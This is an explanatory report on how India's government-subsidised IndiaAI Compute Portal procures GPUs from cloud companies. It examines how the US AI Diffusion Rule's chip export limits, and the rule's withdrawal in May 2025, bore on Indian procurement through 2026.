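# The IndiaAI Compute Portal and US chip export controls

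## How the IndiaAI Compute Portal obtains its chips

The IndiaAI Compute Portal is an Indian government website where startups, researchers, students and public bodies rent AI chips at subsidised hourly rates. American firms designed the chips, which private cloud companies keep in their data centres. The United States controls exports of such chips, so its decisions can change what Indian cloud companies can buy and what the portal can offer. In January 2025, while India was choosing the portal's first suppliers, the US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip imports by India and many other countries. The government withdrew the rule that May, days before companies had to comply.

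Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for games and 3D graphics but also suit the training of AI models because they carry out many calculations at once. Developers who cannot afford to own GPUs can rent them over the internet, which the law firm King & Wood Mallesons calls GPU-as-a-service in its guide to the US rules. The portal is a publicly subsidised service of this kind. Its catalogue includes some AI chips that are not strictly GPUs, such as Amazon's Trainium, but Indian officials count them as GPUs. The processing capacity that all these chips provide is usually called compute.

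Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls on AI chips. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the product, the destination country and the recipient.

The portal belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that the Indian cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion (a crore is ten million). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it through a unit called IndiaAI. The Mission has seven parts, including datasets, skills and startup finance. The compute part had a target of at least 10,000 GPUs, far more than the state already had. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a written answer to parliament, lists two public AI systems with a total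 of 656 Nvidia A100 chips, and another 1,132 GPUs being commissioned under a separate supercomputing programme.

### From the chip designer to the user

Cloud companies such as Yotta Data Services and E2E Networks, not the government, buy the chips. They order them from Nvidia or another American designer, or through a server maker, and install them in India. The ministry stated in its bid document that its invitation to companies was not an offer of a procurement agreement, Business Standard, an Indian business daily, reported in August 2024. IndiaAI promised to pay only for services that approved users had consumed, and only up to the approved subsidy. A company had to make at least 1,000 compute units available on its cloud within six months of signing, and it bore the loss if nobody rented them.

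The ministry grants the company empanelment, which is approval to supply a stated number of GPUs at a stated hourly price. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes how the price is set. Companies bid separately for each type and configuration of chip. The lowest bid, which Indian tenders call L1, becomes the price for that category, and the other bidders may join only if they agree to match it. Empanelment lasts 36 months and may be extended by 12.

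| Chip | Lowest bidder | On-demand price per hour | After a 40% subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | E2E Networks | ₹170 | ₹102 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | NxtGen | ₹140 | ₹84 |
| AMD MI300X | Jio Platforms | ₹210.28 | ₹126.17 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | NxtGen | ₹64 | ₹38.40 |
| Nvidia L4 | E2E Networks | ₹50 | ₹30 |

The prices in the table are the winning bids of January 2025 for a single chip. Users who commit for longer pay less. E2E's H100, for example, fell to ₹130 an hour on a 12-month reservation. The H200 was cheaper than the H100 despite being newer, which suggests that the bids reflect how keen each company was to win a category as much as what its hardware cost.

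To use a GPU, an applicant first registers on the portal with a government digital identity and shows that it meets the criteria in IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* A researcher can qualify with an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each) or with 150 citations in total. A startup must be officially recognized as such, have experience in AI, and have either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. The applicant then submits a project proposal with an estimated bill. According to IndiaAI, the portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, and a committee decides on larger ones once a month. An approval lapses if the user does not start within 30 days.

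A small team can run eight GPUs day and night for 26 days, a total of 4,992 GPU-hours, without going before the committee. On E2E's H100s, this would cost about ₹850,000. The Mission would pay up to ₹340,000, and the user would pay the rest, at least ₹510,000, directly to E2E. The 40% ceiling does not apply to companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the government covers their whole compute cost. If the lowest bidder cannot fill an order, the next lowest gets the chance, according to the trade publication Convergence Now.

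Under this arrangement, a US export rule would affect MeitY only indirectly. The legal duty to comply falls on whoever ships the chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, places this duty on "exporters, reexporters, and transferors", which for the portal means Nvidia or the firm that sells the servers. The cloud company imports the chips, so its order is delayed or fails if a licence does not come through. MeitY is not a party to the sale, so it would notice a restriction only later, when a company could not install GPUs it had promised.

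In some cases, even the empanelled company is probably not the importer. *10 Firms to Provide 14,000 GPUs* (Agrawal, 2025), a Hindustan Times report, names "AWS's managed service providers" among the firms with chips ready for use. These providers resell AWS, Amazon's cloud service. One of the ten companies, Locuz Enterprise Solutions, offered Amazon's chips in its bid, listing them under the names Amazon gives its own rental machines. Amazon presumably owns the hardware behind such an offer and brought it into the country.

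According to Agrawal, the Mission has ₹4,563.36 crore for compute over five years, or 44% of its budget. Under the first-round terms, though, a company would receive that money only after users had run their jobs, long after it had paid for the chips.

### The first bidding round

IndiaAI published its call for bids on 16 August 2024. More than 50 service providers came to a meeting that month. IndiaAI answered their questions and then moved the deadline to 28 November. IndiaAI's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services* names the 19 companies that bid, a mix of large groups (Jio Platforms, Tata Communications), specialist cloud firms and small resellers. Thirteen passed a first check and presented their plans to a technical committee, which qualified ten. The ministry opened those ten companies' price bids on 22 January 2025 and announced the results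 on 30 January.

The companies had therefore submitted their original bids about six weeks before BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule cannot explain the quantities and prices in them.

The ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs, nearly twice the target. The average price was ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, or ₹150 for the more powerful chips, and MeitY put the average discount from market prices at 42%. The hourly prices are more reliable than the discount, which depends on the market price used for comparison. In the ministry's own price list, E2E offers a single H100 SXM at ₹170 an hour against a "market price" of ₹480, a discount of 65%. E2E also offers modules of eight for ₹1,360 an hour, which is still ₹170 per chip, but the list gives their market price as ₹11,208, or about ₹1,400 per chip, so the discount becomes 88%. A government backgrounder, Press Information Bureau's *India's AI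 Revolution* (2025), gives the global cost of GPU time as $2.50 to $3 an hour. If that range refers to chips of the H100's class, E2E's price of roughly $2 was between a fifth and a third lower before any subsidy, a much smaller discount than those in the ministry's list.

Most of the chips offered were Nvidia's. According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), they included 12,896 H100s (69% of the total) and 1,480 newer H200s. The rest included AMD's MI300X and MI325X, Intel's Gaudi 2, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, and less powerful or older Nvidia models. All four designers are American and subject to the same export authority, which limits how much the ministry can spread its risk by using several suppliers. India was still planning its own GPU, which the government hoped to have within three to five years.

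Supply was concentrated among the Indian buyers as well. In a later IndiaAI table covering further bidding rounds, Yotta accounts for 8,192 of 16,496 H100s.

Of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, the bidders had already installed 14,461 and could offer them immediately. A restriction on new shipments could have delayed the 4,232 they had yet to install, but it would not have removed chips already running in data centres in India.

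The official totals diverge after the announcement of 30 January. Companies had until 14 February to match the lowest (L1) bids, and Agrawal reported that they did so for only about 14,000 GPUs, which accounts for the first drop. Over 10,000 of these were already available, and companies including Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacenters were to buy the other 4,000. Since the number still to be bought hardly changed, most of the GPUs that dropped out must have been installed ones whose owners would not rent them at the L1 price. Price seems enough to explain their withdrawal without the US rule.

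MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to parliament of 21 March, gives a precise figure of 14,517 GPUs at L1 rates. The same number appears in MeitY's answer of 12 March, *एआई चिपों पर अमरीकी निर्यात प्रतिबंधों का प्रभाव* ("Effect of American export restrictions on AI chips", 2025). For that earlier answer, two members had asked whether the government had assessed how the restrictions would affect India's access to GPUs and their cost. The minister of state gave the number of GPUs, the price and the subsidy, but no assessment of the restrictions.

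In May the Press Information Bureau announced 15,916 GPUs on top of an "existing 18,417". The existing count had risen again, by 3,900 since March, and it is unclear where those GPUs came from. IndiaAI had opened a second call for bids in February, but the announcement seems to count its results in the 15,916. Companies may have agreed after the deadline to match the lowest prices, which would bring the total back close to the original offer. The safest figure for early 2025 is 14,517, because the ministry tied it to an agreed price.

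### What licence an H100 needed before January 2025

The bidders had acquired their installed chips while US export controls barely affected India. BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly to keep them from China, and widened the controls a year later. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the rule that applied from November 2023. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip above certain performance thresholds to any country in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country was also in group A:5 or A:6. The US government places countries in D:1 over national security concerns, in D:4 over missile technology concerns, and in D:5 because they are under a US arms embargo.

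The H100 was above the thresholds, but India was in none of those groups. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024), the official list as of November 2024, does not include India anywhere in group D. Membership of group A:5 or A:6 would also have been enough for an exemption under the 2023 test. BIS moved India into A:5 in August 2018 through *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018), and before that India was in A:6, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Rule Reduces Export License Requirements for India* (2018).

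An American supplier could therefore ship H100s to an Indian-owned cloud company without a licence, and the 2023 test set no limit on the number. Suppliers did need a licence to ship them to some of India's neighbours and competitors for data centres, including Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would normally presume approval for those four countries, but it presumed denial for China.

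Buyers anywhere in the world, including in India, needed a licence if they or their ultimate parent company had their headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese-owned data centre in Mumbai would have needed one, but Jio and Tata Communications did not.

The AI Diffusion Rule supports this reading, because BIS included a transitional clause for shipments that had been allowed "without a license" but would no longer be from 15 May 2025. King & Wood Mallesons likewise describes the earlier controls on chips such as the H100 as aimed primarily at China and certain embargoed countries.

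### The launch

According to NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, launched the portal and a platform for public datasets in New Delhi on 6 March 2025, at an event for the Mission's first anniversary. Reports of the number of GPUs differed from the first day. The Week's *Ashwini Vaishnaw launches IndiaAI compute portal dataset platform AIKosha other initiatives* (2025) reported that users would have access to more than 18,000, while the financial site Upstox quoted a figure of 14,000 from the launch. Both figures were well above the target of 10,000. Companies still had to buy about 4,000 of the chips, and their American suppliers would have to start complying with the new rule in ten weeks.

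## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed India to import

The AI Diffusion Rule would have ended India's licence-free access to the H100. BIS extended the licence requirement for chips of this class to every country, with exceptions and quantity limits that depended on the destination and the buyer. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. A shipment already on its way to port on 15 May could go ahead under the old terms if the exporter completed it by 16 June.

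BIS wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, where Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy them. It also wanted the clusters that train the most advanced AI models to stay in the United States or in countries where it saw little risk of theft or misuse. Earlier controls had restricted even small numbers of chips going to particular countries, while the new ones dealt with large quantities going almost anywhere, so BIS left small orders almost unrestricted and applied its strictest conditions to big data centres.

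Analysts usually describe the result as three tiers of countries. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based in Tier 1 could import chips for use there without a licence once they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and BIS kept its near-ban on chip exports to them. All other countries were in Tier 2, so India started on the same terms as Switzerland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. India's place in country group A:5 no longer made it easier to import chips as powerful as the H100.

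The licence requirement depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its chips would be installed. An Indian cloud company that wanted to install H100s in London would still have needed a licence, because the Tier 1 exemption covered only companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries.

### How many H100s made up the country allocation

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so that one limit could cover chips of different designs. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations (how many binary digits each number has). An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

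990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

The country allocation was 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. Heim (2025) used this calculation in the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) also put the allocation at roughly 50,000 H100s.

*Computational Resource Control*, published in February 2025 by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, arrived at half that number. It objected that Heim had used the H100's "dense" speed, which applies when the chip processes every number in a matrix. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the numbers. At that speed, an H100 counts as 31,664 TPP and the allocation falls to about 24,950 chips. MP-IDSA based its reading on a BIS instruction to use the highest theoretical speed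 the manufacturer claims.

Heim's reading is correct. The technical notes to 3A090, the export classification that covers these chips, define TPP as the dense value for a chip that can process both sparse and dense matrices. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote this classification in October 2023 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so the definition predates the AI Diffusion Rule. A later rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) is consistent with the dense count, since it gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 has the same peak processing speed as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,840 by the dense count and more than 31,000 by the sparse count.

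The number of chips the allocation covered also depended on the model. According to MP-IDSA, an article in The Diplomat equated the 790 million TPP with 50,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, but an A100 counts as only 4,992 TPP, so the allocation would have covered about 158,000 of them. It would have covered fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Sahu and Rao (2025) estimated that 43,500 B200s would use as much TPP as 100,000 H100s. At that rate, India's allocation would have covered about 21,700 B200s.

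BIS applied the limits only to powerful chips, which it defined as those with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their TPP was also high enough relative to their chip area. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's H20, a weaker relative of the H100, fell below the threshold.

### Licences and small orders

An Indian buyer could have obtained chips under several limits. The table converts each one into H100s.

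| Limit | TPP | H100s, approx. | How it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | 790 million | 49,900 | All of India, 2025–2027 |
| Country allocation with a US–India agreement | Up to 1,580 million | 99,700 | All of India, 2025–2027 |
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Each customer, each calendar year |
| NVEU, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | Each company's total in India |
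| NVEU, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 99,900 | Each company's total in India |
| NVEU, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 269,700 | Each company's total in India |
| NVEU, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,700 | Each company's total in India |

Exporters would ordinarily have applied to BIS for a licence, with a purchase order for the exact quantity. The licence would generally last a year. BIS would presume approval until its licences for India added up to the country allocation, then follow a policy of denial. Sahu and Rao describe this as first come, first served. Chips that failed, or that their owners moved or resold, would no longer count towards the allocation, so more could be imported.

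The 50,000 chips were the total for the three years from 2025 to 2027, though some Indian coverage described them as a yearly quota. The rule's introduction may have contributed to the mistake, because BIS wrote there at one point that it would add up the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". Under the binding text, however, BIS would count licences "cumulatively beginning in 2025".

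The US government could as much as double India's allocation if India gave assurances that it would protect the chips. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, put the increased maximum at roughly 100,000 high-end GPUs. BIS created a list of countries that had given such assurances but published it with no countries on it, so India would have had to negotiate a place, like every other country in the middle tier.

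Smaller purchases needed no licence. Under License Exception LPP, a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year after certifying that the order would not take it over the limit. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of shipping. These orders would not have reduced the country allocation, because BIS counted only licensed chips towards it.

An Indian company could buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. This was also often mistaken for a limit on its total purchases, but a company could apply for a licence or for NVEU status to buy more. Nothing in the exception prevented it from buying its first 1,700 chips each year without a licence and the rest with one.

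The exception had two limits that mattered for Indian cloud companies. BIS treated the ultimate parent as the customer, so subsidiaries of one conglomerate would have shared a single allowance of 1,700. The exporter also had to sell directly to the owner of the chips, so a company that bought from an Indian distributor could not have used the exception, even for a handful of servers.

### Validated companies

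A company that wanted tens of thousands of chips could apply to become a National Validated End User (NVEU). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would approve the company once, and suppliers could then ship to its Indian data centres without a separate licence for each order. According to BIS's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, shipments to such a company would no longer count towards the country allocation. Several companies could hold the status in India at once, each with its own limit.

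Those limits rose every quarter through 2026. BIS set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. They applied to the total a company had installed, not to what it could add each quarter. BIS excluded chips exported before 2025 from the country allocation but wrote no such exclusion for NVEUs, so a company's older chips probably counted towards its own limit. Yotta, the largest H100 supplier on the portal, would still have been well below the limit for the first quarter of 2025. Its 8,192 H100s come to about 130 million TPP, a fifth of that limit.

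Sahu and Rao called the NVEU route the "cornerstone" of chip procurement for Indian companies. By 2027 one company could have installed about three times as many H100-equivalents as xAI's Colossus, which they described as the world's largest public AI cluster at the time. The conditions were demanding, however:

- The data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard that US agencies apply to cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data, along with extra controls. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to comply with this and with the rules on AI cybersecurity and staff vetting.
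- The rooms that held the servers could have no windows. The site needed a guard patrol at all hours, or an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes.
- The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese manufacturers, or on those of other embargoed countries.
- It had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and report twice a year on the chips it held.
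- The company, its parents and its subsidiaries had to be free of ties to military and intelligence users, including joint research. BIS did not name particular countries in this condition, so an Indian group with a defence business would have needed to ask how it applied.

If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed NVEU status. Even after importing chips, an NVEU needed BIS's permission to train a closed model (one whose trained parameters the developer keeps private) with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in India, unless an open model of similar ability already existed.

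Approval was also partly outside the company's control. BIS wrote in one place that it "may" seek assurances from the host country's government, but its guidelines made an arrangement between the two governments a condition for companies from middle-tier countries. Either government could end the arrangement, and BIS could then revoke the company's status. Sahu and Rao thought it implausible that an Indian company would get approval without assurances between the governments. They also expected that meeting FedRAMP High, which is routine for the largest American cloud companies, would strain smaller Indian operators.

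### American cloud companies and an older route

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have brought chips into India under a different status, Universal Validated End User (UVEU), which was open only to companies headquartered in Tier 1. A single approval covered data centres in every country outside Tier 3. In return, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

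The 7% was a share of the AI computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned worldwide. A company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could have installed the equivalent of 35,000 in India, none of which would have counted towards India's allocation. It would have had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. On the portal, this route mattered mainly to suppliers that resold an American cloud company's services, as Amazon's Indian partners did.

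Another possible route was the general validated-end-user programme, which BIS had introduced in 2007, but its status was unclear. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS again named China and India as the only eligible destinations. It set no TPP limit for the programme and did not explain how it related to the limits on AI chips, so an Indian cloud company would have had to ask BIS before planning a large order around it. Sahu and Rao doubted the programme's relevance now that India had joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. MP-IDSA read India's inclusion as a broader allowance, but also as a sign of continued American caution, since the only other country on the list was China.

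### Indian demand against the limits

The portal's first bidding round would have fit well within the country allocation. Its 12,896 H100s come to about 204 million TPP, or 26% of the allocation. Counting all 18,693 GPUs in the round as H100s would raise that to 37%. But bidders had already installed 14,461 of the GPUs, almost certainly with chips exported before 2025, so those would not have counted against the allocation. If counted as H100s, the remaining 4,232 would have used about 67 million TPP, or 8.5% of it.

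It is less clear how BIS would have treated chips that arrived between 13 January and 15 May 2025. BIS said in its introduction to the rule that exports would count from 13 January. But the binding text counts only chips that BIS had licensed, and suppliers did not yet need a licence to export them to India.

MP-IDSA warned that the rule presented "substantial challenges" for India's plan to build a 10,000-GPU system. Its own calculation gives this warning little support, since even its mistaken figure of 24,950 H100s is about two and a half times the number of GPUs planned. In the same brief, MP-IDSA acknowledged that most middle-tier countries needed less computing power than the limits allowed.

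India's total demand is a better reason for concern than the portal's. Yotta's chief executive put the country's imports at 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year. If these were H100s and all came in under licences, India would have used up its allocation between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027. If they were B200s, the allocation would have lasted about a year.

Some imports would not have needed a licence, though. If five companies had each imported the full 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception, about 25,500 chips over three years would not have counted towards the allocation. That would have left between 34,500 and 49,500 chips needing licences, just inside the allocation. The exception would have helped much less with newer hardware, since its limit of 26.9 million TPP covers only about 740 B200s. NVEU status for some companies, or an agreement with Washington to double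 the allocation, would have made far more difference.

Under the rule, most of the portal's suppliers would have needed certificates and had to buy directly from the exporter. A company that needed more than 1,700 H100s in a year would have had to wait for a licence, with a presumption of approval while the allocation lasted. Jio Platforms and CtrlS were among the companies due to buy the last 4,000 or so GPUs of the first round, and might have needed a licence if they had bought most of those GPUs in a single year.

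The rule would have most affected companies planning clusters of tens of thousands of chips, because they would have depended on NVEU status, and therefore on relations between the two governments. If they had failed to get that status and used ordinary licences instead, smaller buyers would have been affected too. A company that wanted 3,000 H100s in late 2027 could have been refused because larger rivals had ordered first.

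## GPU procurement and US controls from January 2025 to December 2026

Between 13 January and 13 May 2025, Indian cloud companies had to plan their purchases around a US rule that had been issued but did not yet bind exporters. In those four months, IndiaAI finished its first bidding round, launched the portal and called for more bids. The table lists the main US decisions and one step by Nvidia alongside the portal's procurement up to the end of 2026.

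| Date | US controls and Nvidia's checks | Procurement for the portal |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Ten companies offer 18,693 GPUs |
| February 2025 | | IndiaAI opens a second call for bids |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces the rule's withdrawal | |
| 30 May 2025 | | MeitY adds 15,916 GPUs, for a total of 34,333 |
| February 2026 | A US–India joint statement mentions trade in GPUs | The minister promises 20,000 more |
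| March 2026 | | The total stands at 38,231 |
| July 2026 | The press reports Nvidia's list of approved Asian buyers | |
| October 2026 | | Officials describe a round for 10,000 GPUs |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for five countries, not including India | |

### How officials and industry reacted

Three days after the rule took effect, unnamed Indian officials told the news agency PTI that they were "evaluating the impact". According to the PTI report, which The Week carried as *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export*, the commerce and electronics ministries were both looking into it. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA), an industry body, expected little effect in the short term. Its president, Ashok Chandak, was more worried about large projects, because companies could not be sure of getting licences. He also pointed out that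 exporters had 120 days to comply, which gave the incoming Trump administration time to change the rule.

The Indian government planned to raise the US curbs on AI chip exports with Washington. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?* reported that MeitY had shared its analysis with the office of Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser. An official told the Economic Times that India would use iCET, a US–India partnership on critical and emerging technology led by the two countries' national security advisers. The official said MeitY and Doval's office had already assessed the implications and that there was no "immediate crisis".

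Parliament never received that assessment. In their question of March 2025, the MPs Praniti Shinde and Kalyan Kale asked about one and, if the government had made none, for its reasons. The English text in Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Lok Sabha Debates* (2025) shows that the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, answered all six parts of their question together and gave no reason. The MPs had also asked how the government would reduce the risks from foreign regulations. He came closest to answering that part when he listed subsidies for Indian chip design and IndiaAI's agreements with Meta, IBM and Microsoft, all American companies.

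In July 2025 another MP, Asaduddin Owaisi, asked about the restrictions as if they still applied, including their likely effect and whether India had asked the United States to reclassify or exempt it. MeitY replied that the US Commerce Department had issued the rule on 15 January, its publication date, and rescinded it on 13 May. The rest of the answer described India's AI strategy. The withdrawal had made the question about future effects moot, but MeitY did not say whether India had contacted Washington, so it remains unclear whether officials ever raised the rule through iCET. There is no sign that Indian lobbying or purchases influenced the withdrawal.

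### The withdrawal of May 2025

BIS announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce the requirements due to start two days later. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a briefing from the law firm Morrison Foerster in the following weeks, summarised critics' argument that the restrictions were too broad and would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, who could then catch up with American industry. The firm concluded that BIS seemed to have accepted this argument, at least for the time being. Several media outlets noted that the announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, where the two governments presented plans for a very large AI campus.

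The AI Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule, which has legal force while the agency can still revise it. An announcement alone does not repeal a regulation, so Indian importers at first depended on BIS keeping its promise not to enforce the rule. Chips could continue to reach India on the terms that had applied since 2023.

BIS also promised a replacement but gave no date or details, and it does not seem to have issued one that applies worldwide. In February 2026 Business Today reported that India faced no export restrictions on advanced AI chips. BIS later added a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries by name, which would have been unnecessary if a general requirement had been in force.

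One of the three guidance documents issued with the announcement affected India's alternatives to American chips. In it, BIS said it presumed that advanced Chinese AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, had been designed or made in violation of US export controls. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from knowingly dealing in goods involved in such a violation without BIS's permission. BIS applied this prohibition to the use of the chips anywhere in the world, and violators could face criminal and administrative penalties. It made an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to evaluate what it can do.

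An Indian cloud company could thus test an Ascend chip but would take a legal risk by renting it out. That risk would be hard to justify for a company that also needed to keep buying from American suppliers. The guidance made the main Chinese substitute much less useful as a fallback if American supply failed, but it did not remove anything from the portal, whose May 2025 price list contains only chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon.

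The other two documents put more work on exporters. BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use its chips to train AI models for Chinese customers. It also listed warning signs of diversion, such as an order from a customer that had received no advanced chips before October 2022. That description could fit an honest Indian company new to the GPU business. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS recommended checking who owned such customers, visiting their data centres and asking them to certify how they would use the chips.

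### Did the rule affect the second round?

The second round is a better test than the first, because IndiaAI opened it in February 2025, when suppliers already knew about the rule. The Ministry of Electronics and IT announced the results on 30 May, 17 days after the rule's withdrawal. Its *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists seven bidders, including Yotta, Sify and Cyfuture, but doesn't give the due date for their bids.

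The second-round bids very probably came before the withdrawal. In the first round, the announcement came nine weeks after the bid deadline. A similar interval would put the second-round deadline at the end of March. If the bids had come after the withdrawal, IndiaAI would have had to receive them, check them and open the prices within 17 days.

If so, the rule did not deter these suppliers from offering nearly 16,000 GPUs. That would be unsurprising, since India could have imported many more. Counted as H100s, the 15,916 GPUs would have used 32% of the country allocation, or about 40% together with those still to be installed from the first round. Some suppliers might have needed licences, though, because seven companies buying 1,700 H100s each under the small-order exception would have reached only 11,900.

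The bids do not show what the bidders thought of the rule. Some may have expected the Trump administration to change it, as Chandak had suggested it could. Others may have planned to offer GPUs they already owned. The ministry did not say how many of the 15,916 GPUs were installed, so it is unclear how far the round depended on new imports.

Prices point the same way as quantities. A supplier that expected chips to become scarce would probably have asked for more per hour, but the lowest bids for a single chip fell or stayed the same:

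| Chip | January 2025 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | ₹170 | ₹153 | −10% |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | ₹140 | ₹140 | None |
| AMD MI300X | ₹210.28 | ₹168.22 | −20% |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹64 | ₹57.60 | −10% |
| Nvidia L4 | ₹50 | ₹45.07 | −10% |

These prices are weak evidence of what the chips cost. Cyfuture's winning bids for the H100, the MI300X and the Gaudi 2 were exactly 10% or 20% below the January prices, so it probably set them by discounting the old prices. Some other bids are difficult to explain by cost, such as Netmagic's offer of one H200 for ₹140 an hour and two for ₹679.74.

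The new round also included Nvidia's B200, which Yotta offered at ₹323 an hour. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, each B200 would have counted as about 2.3 H100s, so a supplier worried about the limits would have had reason to avoid it.

A company could also have reacted without changing its bid, by ordering early to beat the 15 May deadline or by waiting to see whether the rule survived. Outlook Business named Reliance, which had recently ordered Nvidia GPUs, and Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E as companies that the rule might affect. Neither Outlook Business nor MeitY's announcements reported that any of them had hurried or delayed an order. Such changes could have gone unreported, because companies seldom publish their delivery schedules. A company with chips on order in early 2025 had an incentive to get them shipped before the deadline.

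### Procurement after the withdrawal

The number of GPUs grew more slowly after the rule was gone, which suggests that the rule had not been holding back Indian purchases. The official total rose from zero to 34,333 between January and the end of May 2025. Over the next ten months it grew by 3,898, to the 38,231 that Prasada reported to parliament, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Users were then paying about ₹65 an hour after the subsidy.

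The totals count GPUs that companies have offered to supply, so they reflect imports only imperfectly. But conditions in India explain the slowdown more easily than US policy does. The Mission already had more than three times its original target, and demand from users was low.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026). The March total did not include them. Eight months after the promise, officials told Business Standard that a round for 10,000 new GPUs was still to be completed. India faced no US licence requirement for these chips during those eight months.

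The number of suppliers grew slowly too. Business Standard counted 14 successful companies, ten from the first round and four from the second. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news agency report from August, gives 15. The suppliers' chips now included some from Google, the fifth designer on the list. All five designers are American.

The latest round shifts the risk of low demand from the companies to the government, which will buy in advance five years of GPU time from the successful bidders and hand it out as applicants come forward. An official told Business Standard that this would give the companies a proper valuation for their GPUs and help them attract investors.

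The lowest bids in the first three rounds averaged nearly ₹115 per GPU per hour. At that price, using 10,000 GPUs continuously for five years would cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget of ₹4,563 crore. The government will presumably buy fewer hours, pay less per hour, recover some of the cost from users or increase the budget.

An advance purchase also makes it easier for a supplier to order chips it does not yet have. To the extent that suppliers do this, the new round will depend more on US export policy than the first, in which bidders had already installed more than three-quarters of the GPUs they offered.

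### The joint statement and Nvidia's list of buyers

In February 2026 India and the United States announced an interim trade agreement. In their joint statement, as quoted by Business Today, they referred to "significantly increasing trade in technology products, including GPUs", but the announcement did not change any export rule. Manish Rawat, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, called it a signal of stable policy, "not a legally binding commitment". He expected any priority for Indian buyers to come through commercial contracts and distributors, since neither government allocates chips. A future US administration could still change course. At the end of November 2026 the two countries were again negotiating a trade deal.

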